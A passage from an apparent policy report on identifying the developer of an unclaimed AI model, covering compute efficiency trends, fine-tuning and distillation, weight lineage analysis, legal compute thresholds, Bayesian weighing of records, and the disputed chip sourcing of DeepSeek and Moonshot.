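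Larger runs and better methods both lower the error, so estimating a halving time would require knowing how much compute went into training each model. Replying to METR in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once, on larger runs. The earlier data fit this account, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite coming out almost three years apart (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz also notes that the test used little text and that a change of tokenizer may distort the comparison.

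If better methods caused the acceleration, small developers may soon be able to copy the results on few chips. If larger training runs caused it, OpenAI's newest models took more chips and electricity than the older ones, and the records of their training are easier for investigators to find.

### Who benefits from the savings

A small developer may not get the full saving. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without individual improvements. Together, the improvements cut compute 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate savings. Most of the historical progress they could account for came from changes that save more in larger runs, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, the transformer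 cut compute 6-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with more compute have gained more from better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates from their results that the compute needed falls about 2.2-fold a year for training runs of 10²³ operations, but this estimate extrapolates from experiments at least 100,000 times smaller.

Better data may favour small developers. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer text cut the compute needed 12-fold and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, halving it every 13 months. Patel and Han think careful text selection matters more for small models because larger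 ones have capacity to spare for poor text.

### DeepSeek-V3 three years later

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in 54 days. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, it falls about 23-fold in three years (2^4.5). A developer could then train an equally capable model in 54 days on about 90 H800s. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the rental bill would fall from $5.3 million to about $240,000. On B200s, at the speed SK Telecom budgeted for, 60 chips would be enough.

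The result depends heavily on which estimate is right.

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Halving time | H800s after one year | H800s after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9-fold | 13 months | 1,090 | 310 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, converted by Epoch AI | 2.2-fold | 10 months | 920 | 180 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 720 | 90 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 205 | 2 |
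| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 3 months | 130 | Less than 1 |

The last two figures in the final column are hard to take literally. At 10-fold a year, compute efficiency would have improved a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which Epoch AI finds implausible because the two models have such similar designs. But a fast rate would matter even if it lasted less than three years. At Epoch AI's best guess, the 90-chip run becomes possible after 16 months instead of three years, and at MIRI's fastest rate, after nine months.

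The table shows how the records would change.

| Record | 2,048 chips | 90 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipments | 256 eight-chip servers | 12 servers |
| Cloud billing | 2.7 million chip-hours, one of few customers that size | 118,000 chip-hours, one of many |
| US remote-access rule | Above the limit of about 760 H100s | About an eighth of the limit |
| Electricity, with cooling | 3 MW | 0.13 MW |
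| Satellite images | Already hard to find | A room in an ordinary building |
| Chip traces in the weights | Type of chip | Type of chip, as before |

The less compute a model needs, the more developers could have afforded to train it. The chips not held by the five largest owners would make about 44,000 clusters of 90 chips, compared with 2,000 clusters of DeepSeek's size. Universities, medium-sized companies and criminals with a few hundred thousand dollars would all be plausible developers. Sales checks would miss many of them, because 60 B200s fit in eight servers and the site visits in the Keelung case applied only to larger orders.

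Small smuggled shipments would also become useful for training. With a 23-fold saving in compute, the 400 A100s that left Tampa could train a model as capable as V3 in less than six weeks instead of more than two years.

The compute formula still works, because a more efficient run has fewer parameters, fewer training tokens or both. Test scores become a worse guide to the developer's size, since a model that matches one released three years earlier could come from a much smaller developer.

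### Fine-tuning somebody else's model

Fine-tuning an open-weight model is far cheaper than even a 90-chip run. Training a model with 70 billion active parameters on another billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations. At the speed assumed earlier for an H800, 16 chips would finish in 21 hours, for less than $700. No sales record, electricity bill or satellite image would single out such a job, and the compute records would point to the maker of the base model rather than the developer who fine-tuned it.

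A fine-tuned model's name and its developer's country are also unreliable evidence of where its weights came from. Nvidia, an American company, states in its documentation that it built some of its Nemotron models on weights from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the company VAIL, tested whether the source of a model's weights can still be detected after further training. Cisco's tool compares weights, while VAIL's compares how models respond to fixed inputs.

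For each Nemotron model, the team looked at the models most similar to it and counted how many were Qwen models.

| Group | Qwen share of nearest models, Cisco tool | Qwen share of nearest models, VAIL tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron on Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron on Nvidia's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Nemotron on Meta's Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| All models in the catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

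Cisco concludes that a model's publisher and country do not reliably predict its technical lineage. Cisco sells tools for this kind of analysis, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. But Nvidia's documentation alone shows that a model published by an American company can be built on Chinese weights.

The tools are less convincing for tracing a single unknown model, because the percentages are group averages and the team already knew each model's ancestry. VAIL's tool also found more Qwen models than expected near the models that Nvidia built on its own weights. Nvidia has used Qwen models to write training data, which could explain the resemblance, but so could shared designs and data. The weight comparison did not show this excess, so for police who have the weight file, it is more reliable than the comparison of responses. A match would still identify only a possible ancestor.

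### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation saves compute by training a small model on a larger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. If a student of DeepSeek-V3 needed the same share of its teacher's training compute, training it would take about 60 H800s for 54 days. DistilBERT is old and tiny, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that distillation alone could save as much compute as three years of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate.

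Epoch AI points out that estimates of software progress usually count only the compute used to train the student model, so some of the apparent savings come from ignoring the run that produced the teacher. This matters for the candidate pool because a small developer can copy an ability with little compute only after another developer has used the compute needed to create it.

Distillation can also create a record, because the provider of a commercial teacher model has the accounts, payments and token counts of whoever queried it. Anthropic, for example, could count the 13 million exchanges that it accused MiniMax of extracting from Claude. Police would first have to work out which model was the teacher, and the available tests give only weak evidence of that. No such record exists if the developer ran an open-weight teacher on its own chips.

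### Spending compute on answers

A model can also become more capable by working longer on each answer. In one comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index when it reasoned before answering and 41 when it did not. Reinforcement learning teaches models to use this extra time well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, longer answers and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived within the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate.

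Police who estimated o3's pre-training compute from its test scores would therefore overestimate it. The scores also depend on compute used for reinforcement learning and for running the model, and the latter shows up in the hosting bills of whoever uses it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of using a model to reach a given benchmark score falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

Hosting bills have the advantage of being more recent than training records. If the hospital attackers ran their model on rented chips, the provider's logs from the week of the attack would probably still exist, but they would identify the user and not necessarily the developer.

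### The strongest models

Efficiency also helps the largest developers. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects. The access effect lets more developers train a model with a given ability, and the performance effect gives every developer a better model from the compute it already has. Large developers will therefore probably reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and smaller developers will follow later.

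Compute records are therefore most useful for tracing a strong model soon after its release. Suppose that training a model with a new ability first takes 10²⁶ operations, about thirty times DeepSeek-V3's compute. If the compute needed halves every eight months, more than three years pass before a cluster like DeepSeek's can reproduce the ability in 54 days. The wait is about 18 months at Epoch AI's best guess of the rate, and about ten months at MIRI's fastest rate. Until then, police can concentrate on the few companies with much larger clusters, provided that nobody stole or leaked the weights.

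Gundlach and colleagues' findings support Pilz and colleagues, because savings that grow with the size of a run reach large developers first. MIRI's estimate implies a much shorter delay but doesn't contradict the order in which developers reach an ability. A more serious challenge is that the size of the largest runs does not rise steadily. Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's data that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pre-training.

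Spending on compute has kept growing, however. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It also estimates that compute spending is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how large any single training run was.

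### Legal compute thresholds

Laws that apply above a fixed number of operations create records of the largest training runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶, the same as President Biden's revoked executive order.

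By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, with 45 to 148 of them above 10²⁶.

The same threshold also misses more models of a given ability over time. If an ability takes 10²⁵ operations today, it will take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in two years at an eight-month halving time, or 10²³ at Epoch AI's best guess. A developer training a model with that ability would then have no duty to notify anyone under the 10²⁵ rule. Some capable models are already below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3's training took a third of the European threshold, and the estimate for Kimi K3's pre-training is 9.7 × 10²⁴, just under it. The Act counts all training compute, so reinforcement learning could have pushed K3's total over the threshold.

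Most fine-tuning falls outside these rules. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the fine-tuner would have to train on about five trillion more to reach that threshold, compared with one billion in the example above.

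Lawmakers could set thresholds by results instead of compute. Pachocki proposes that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on pre-training loss, and not cross each one until they can monitor their models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but points out that pre-training loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Unlike a limit on operations, a limit on loss would account for better training methods. But laboratories would have to measure the loss themselves, so the limit would create no record of a hidden developer.

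## Combining the records to name a developer

One record is rarely enough to name the developer of an unclaimed model. Any company that trains on Blackwell chips can leave a trace of them, and many customers rent enough chips for a large run. Several records together can still narrow the candidates to one, because few other developers will match them all.

Suppose the police in the hospital case list ten developers, A to J, that had the staff and money to train the model. The weights carry a trace of Blackwell chips, which only A to E had. Cloud billing records show that A and B each leased about 2,000 Blackwells in the right months, while the police find no suitable lease for C, D or E. Electricity bills can't separate A from B because both rented chips in the same building. A job log separates them by showing that A's chips spent 75 days on one job, which ended two weeks before the anonymous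 account posted the file. An engineer who had worked on the run could also identify the developer.

### From elimination to odds

Records seldom rule anyone out completely. C may have rented from a provider that the police didn't ask, and F may have created its starting weights on a borrowed Blackwell. It is safer to let each record change the odds between two developers:

- new odds of A against B = old odds × (chance of the record if A trained the model ÷ chance of the record if B did)

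This is Bayes' theorem, and forensic scientists call the fraction the likelihood ratio. The shared building's electricity bill has a ratio of 1 because it would look the same whichever tenant trained the model.

For the ten developers, suppose that:

- a Blackwell trace would appear 90% of the time if one of A to E trained the model, and 5% of the time if one of F to J did;
- the police would find a suitable lease 80% of the time for the real developer, and 10% of the time for an innocent one;
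- A's log would show one long job of the right date 90% of the time if A trained the model, and 5% of the time if A didn't, since A might have trained something else.

| Developer | At the start | After the chip trace | After the lease search | After A's job log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 19% | 48% | 94% |
| B | 10% | 19% | 48% | 5% |
| C, D and E | 10% each | 19% each | 1.3% each | 0.1% each |
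| F to J | 10% each | 1% each | Under 0.1% each | Under 0.1% each |

The lease search changes the odds most. Finding a lease is eight times as likely for the real developer as for an innocent one, and finding none is four and a half times as likely for an innocent one as for the real one. The search therefore multiplies the odds of A against C by 36. If an engineer then told police about working on the run at A, and such a statement were fifty times as likely if true as if false, the probability that A trained the model would rise to about 99.9%.

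Most of these inputs are guesses. DePue's 24 correct results give the police some basis for the chip figures, but nobody has measured how many innocent companies hold a lease of the right size. If 30% did, the combined probability for A and B after the lease search would be 85% instead of 96%. Police should try a range of values and distrust a result that depends on a single value.

The real developer may also be missing from the list. Suppose the police give an unlisted company a 10% chance at the start and a 50% chance of leaving a Blackwell trace. After the lease search, the company's chance is still almost 4%, higher than that of C, D or E. Finding no lease counts against C because the police looked for one, but they didn't look for leases held by companies they hadn't thought of.

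### One source counted twice

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the records are independent, so that a mistake in one doesn't make the same mistake in another more likely. Suppose the police think A and B are equally likely to have trained the model. A newspaper, citing an unnamed source, then reports that A did. If such a report is five times as likely when A trained the model as when B did, the odds in favor of A become 5 to 1, a probability of 83%.

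The next week a minister announces that A trained the model. If the police apply another likelihood ratio of five, the odds rise from 5 to 1 (83%) to 25 to 1 (96%). But the minister may have got the information from the person who spoke to the newspaper. In that case the minister would have made the announcement whether that person was right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 83%.

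Often the police can't tell whether the minister was repeating the tip or had a separate source. Suppose the two are equally likely, and that a separate source would have named A half the time if A was the developer and a tenth of the time if B was. The announcement's likelihood ratio is then (0.5 + 0.25) ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.4, which raises the probability that A was the developer to 87%.

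Technical records can share a source as well. A tenant's invoice and meter readings may both come from the site operator's billing system, so a dishonest operator could falsify both. If an analyst estimated a site's power from its number of chips, that estimate can't be used to check the number of chips.

### The accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot

The nearest real case is the reverse of the hospital one. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish models under their own names, so nobody disputes who trained them, but people dispute which chips they used, where the chips were and how the companies got them.

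In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwells. According to Bloomberg's summary, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the sources said that workers installed the chips in data centres in countries that could lawfully buy them, companies that develop server equipment inspected them, and smugglers then dismantled them and shipped them to China. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no substantiation of such "phantom datacenters", which is weaker than denying that they existed.

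Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that a senior Trump administration official said on 23 February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, but expected the company to remove technical signs of the chips before releasing the model. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not reply. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticised American export controls but did not address the claim.

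Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X on 22 July 2026 that Moonshot had obtained servers containing GB300 chips and had also gained access to such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 five days earlier. Kratsios presented the acquisition and the access in Thailand as facts, and only the training as likely. He published no evidence, as ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) notes.

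Neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment. According to The Standard's *US accuses Chinas Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable*, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called the comments "entirely unfounded" and said China respects intellectual property. The remark about intellectual property concerns another accusation in the same post, that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3.

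The distillation claim has little public support either. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million interactions with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, leaving only about three million for the other two. Those figures predate K3 by five months and don't show that Moonshot used Fable for it. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence.

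### Conflicting accounts of Kimi K3

In one of at least two press accounts of the computing behind Kimi K3, unnamed sources told The Information that Moonshot used Nvidia Blackwell chips in the data centres of two Chinese firms. Neither firm had enough chips, so Moonshot reportedly had to link eight-chip servers across data centres (Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (2026)).

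The Next Web, describing a Bloomberg report, says Moonshot trained K3 on the 20,000 chips it has from Alibaba, which sources identified as H200s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but would not say which chips they were. Reuters described the report more cautiously, saying the cluster accounts for a key portion of the computing behind Moonshot's Kimi models. The Next Web also cites a person familiar with Moonshot who confirmed that the company can get access to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia but did not specify whether it rents or buys them.

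The weights help distinguish between these accounts. K3's 152-core match fits the GB300s that Kratsios named but not the usual eight-chip servers, whose B200s or B300s have 148 cores. It also counts against training on Alibaba's Hoppers alone. Moonshot could still have created the weights on a 72-chip rack and done most of the training on other machines, so all the accounts might be partly right.

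Smugglers reportedly prefer eight-chip servers because they are easier to move. That fits DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose weights match 148 cores, but not DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights match 152.

Loan documents added another lead in November. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, reports that Bloomberg saw papers in which Moonshot rented 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, in western China, for $64.8 million. These servers did not train K3, because the deal dates from August and K3 came out in July. There are also too few of them, since with eight chips each they would take almost two years to do the 4.3 million chip-hours that DePue estimates for K3.

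### Which links the evidence supports

The officials made their claims about the chips before anyone outside the companies could examine the weights. DeepSeek's V4 models came out about two months after the Reuters report, and Moonshot released K3's weights in the week after Kratsios's post. The officials therefore can't have relied on the published weights, and DePue's tests on real chips don't rely on the officials' claims. This is the case's best example of two independent pieces of evidence that agree.

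That agreement gives the officials' other claims some credibility, but how much depends on where they learned about the chips. The Information had reported DeepSeek's Blackwells two months before the Reuters article, so the official could have been repeating the same source. Reuters treated the remark as government confirmation, but it is confirmation only if the government had its own information.

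| Link | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek's V4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Moonshot, by its own account | DeepSeek, by its own account |
| Type of chip | Supported by the weights, which match a GB200 or GB300 | Supported by the weights; a B300 reproduced V4-Flash's starting values |
| Number of chips | Estimated at 2,000 to 3,000, if the same type of chip did the training | Estimated at 1,000 to 1,500 for V4-Flash and 2,000 to 2,500 for V4-Pro, on the same condition |
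| Place | No published record; claims point to Thailand and China | No published record; an official said Inner Mongolia |
| How the company got access | No published record of buying or renting GB300s | Unnamed sources described smuggling |
| Breach of US rules | Not shown | Not shown |

DePue's estimates for the two V4 models add up to 3,000 to 4,000 chips if DeepSeek trained them at the same time. This agrees with the "several thousand" reported in The Information, but many other companies also have several thousand chips.

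The model's weights don't show whether it was trained in Thailand or China, as Unemployment Labs acknowledges, so their likelihood ratio between the two is 1. Most of the legal question depends on the location, because Chinese companies could generally rent chips in Thailand lawfully at the time. Even buying the chips might have been lawful if Moonshot did so through a foreign subsidiary, using the loophole Stanciuc described.

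Supplier records could fill some of these gaps. In January 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House's China committee, wrote to the Commerce Department about records of the technical support Nvidia gave DeepSeek for using H800 chips (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026)). Those records included the developer's name and details of its work on a particular model. Similar records from whoever maintained the GB300s could show which company's engineers asked for help and from where.

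### False leads

The Qingyang papers show how a genuine document can mislead. The owner of the servers, a Beijing company called Lingmeixin, borrowed 200 million yuan (about $30 million) to buy them and pledged both the servers and its contract with Moonshot as security. A bank can inspect servers more easily than it can check a contract, and a contract with a famous tenant makes a loan look safer, so a borrower has a reason to exaggerate or invent one. The papers are therefore better evidence that the chips existed than that Moonshot was the customer.

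Moonshot says it has no business relationship with the owner and did not take part in the financing. The denial has some weight, because a false statement would be risky for a company that plans to list in Hong Kong early in 2027. But the denial would still be literally true if Moonshot rented the servers through an intermediary. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. The name could have been deleted either to hide a real tenant or to correct an error.

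Developers can also plant false traces in the weights. The rule that determines the order of the starting values is public, so a program could write them in Hopper order on any machine. A Chinese company has no obvious reason to fake a Blackwell trace, because that would bring it trouble, but it might well fake a Hopper one. Hopper traces are therefore weaker evidence in models that began training after DePue's report. A developer could also copy the seed and layout of a rival's model, and a comparison of starting values would then point to the rival.

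When several customers use one cluster, as in the hospital example, the site's physical records fit all of them. It would therefore be hard to tell which customer had trained an unclaimed model on the Alibaba cluster unless Alibaba kept the job logs. Separate cases can also be confused because they involve the same country. According to Setboonsarng's *Thailand's SiamAI Denies Exporting US AI Servers to China*, the Thai company has denied shipping AI servers to China. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using chips inside Thailand, which is a different allegation, so the two stories don't support each other.

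Satellite analysts can go wrong by misidentifying equipment, as Epoch AI did in Wisconsin, or by already expecting a certain answer. Suppose an analyst hears an official's claim that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips are in Inner Mongolia, then finds new chillers at Ulanqab, which is in that region. The chillers would be there whether the tenant was DeepSeek or ByteDance and whether the chips came from Nvidia or Huawei, so they would add no support to the claim.

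Secret intelligence is harder to weigh than any of these. Outsiders don't know whether the officials relied on intercepted messages, an informant inside the company or a newspaper article, and each would deserve a different ratio. Outsiders can treat all the anonymous claims as one source unless something shows otherwise, and give more credit to details that others can test later. DePue's examination of the weights supported the claim about DeepSeek's chips, and a data centre in Thailand could support the claim about that country by disclosing its customers.

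### How much proof is enough

The same evidence may justify a search but not a sanction or a conviction. American law has a different standard for each.

| Decision | What the government needs | Position in the ten-developer example |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an investigation | A credible lead | All ten developers |
| Search warrant | Probable cause, which can be less than an even chance | Probably A and B, at 48% each |
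| Trade blacklist (the Entity List) | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company acts or may act against US security or foreign policy | Possibly A and B, if the model threatens US security |
| Civil fine | A breach that is more likely than not | A, at 94%, if the run broke a rule |
| Criminal conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt of every part of the offence | Perhaps A, once the engineer testifies |

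Courts do not set percentages for these standards, so the last column is only a guide. A conviction also requires more than naming the developer. For an export crime, prosecutors must prove that the chips went somewhere without a required licence and that the defendant acted wilfully, and even a perfect match between K3 and a GB300 would not prove either.

The Commerce Department can use classified information to blacklist a company, but prosecutors must show a criminal defendant the evidence against them, sometimes in summary. Kratsios's claims might therefore be enough to blacklist a company even if prosecutors could never use them at trial.

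Whether the government imposes sanctions depends on politics as well as evidence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was considering blacklisting and sanctions, and Thairath Online reported that sanctions might follow if the government confirmed intellectual-property violations. Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that an administration official called the talks about blacklisting Moonshot preliminary.

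The US was about to add DeepSeek to its Entity List in June over alleged support for China's military and intelligence services, but the White House reportedly held off to avoid raising tensions (Morales 2026, *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*). The absence of a sanction is therefore weak evidence that the government lacks proof.

### Who could pool the records

In the Moonshot case, a nonprofit analysed the weights, journalists found the loan papers and officials have the intelligence. Proposals since 2025 for pooling such records would cover only some of them. Seferis and Fist's scheme for cloud providers would leave out chip sales, electricity and weights, and Malaysia's proposed registry would cover only chip shipments.

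The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a possible precedent. Since 2018 it has had a team that identifies who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The team combines samples, images, documents and witness statements, publishes its reasoning, and names a party when there are reasonable grounds to believe that party was responsible. An equivalent for AI would need access to records from Nvidia, cloud companies and utilities, and China could refuse to supply any records.

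US congressional committees are collecting some of the records. At Jensen Huang's hearing before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He also said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all related documents and correspondence, according to the transcript published by Hendrix. Such a demand could keep support tickets and sales files from disappearing, but it would not bind the data centres, which hold the job logs.

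Nvidia's own files may be incomplete. House lawmakers questioned its general counsel, Tim Teter. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, concluded that nobody had really been in charge of export compliance, because Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, had pointed to Teter and Teter said it wasn't him (ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026)). Schifrin (2026), in *'Willful blindness'*, reports that Huang also denied having a role in critical vetting procedures.

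At the Senate hearing, Pete Ricketts, a Republican, called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. The committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Lutnick's department receives the export licence applications and is running the inquiry into Chinese firms' access to chips, so his hearing could reveal more about Moonshot than Huang's did.

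The House intelligence committee has asked Huang to testify on 9 December about foreign espionage. The session will be classified, so if it produces evidence about where the chips went, outsiders will again have to rely on officials' accounts of it. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) called the scrutiny of Huang a pretext for tougher chip restrictions.
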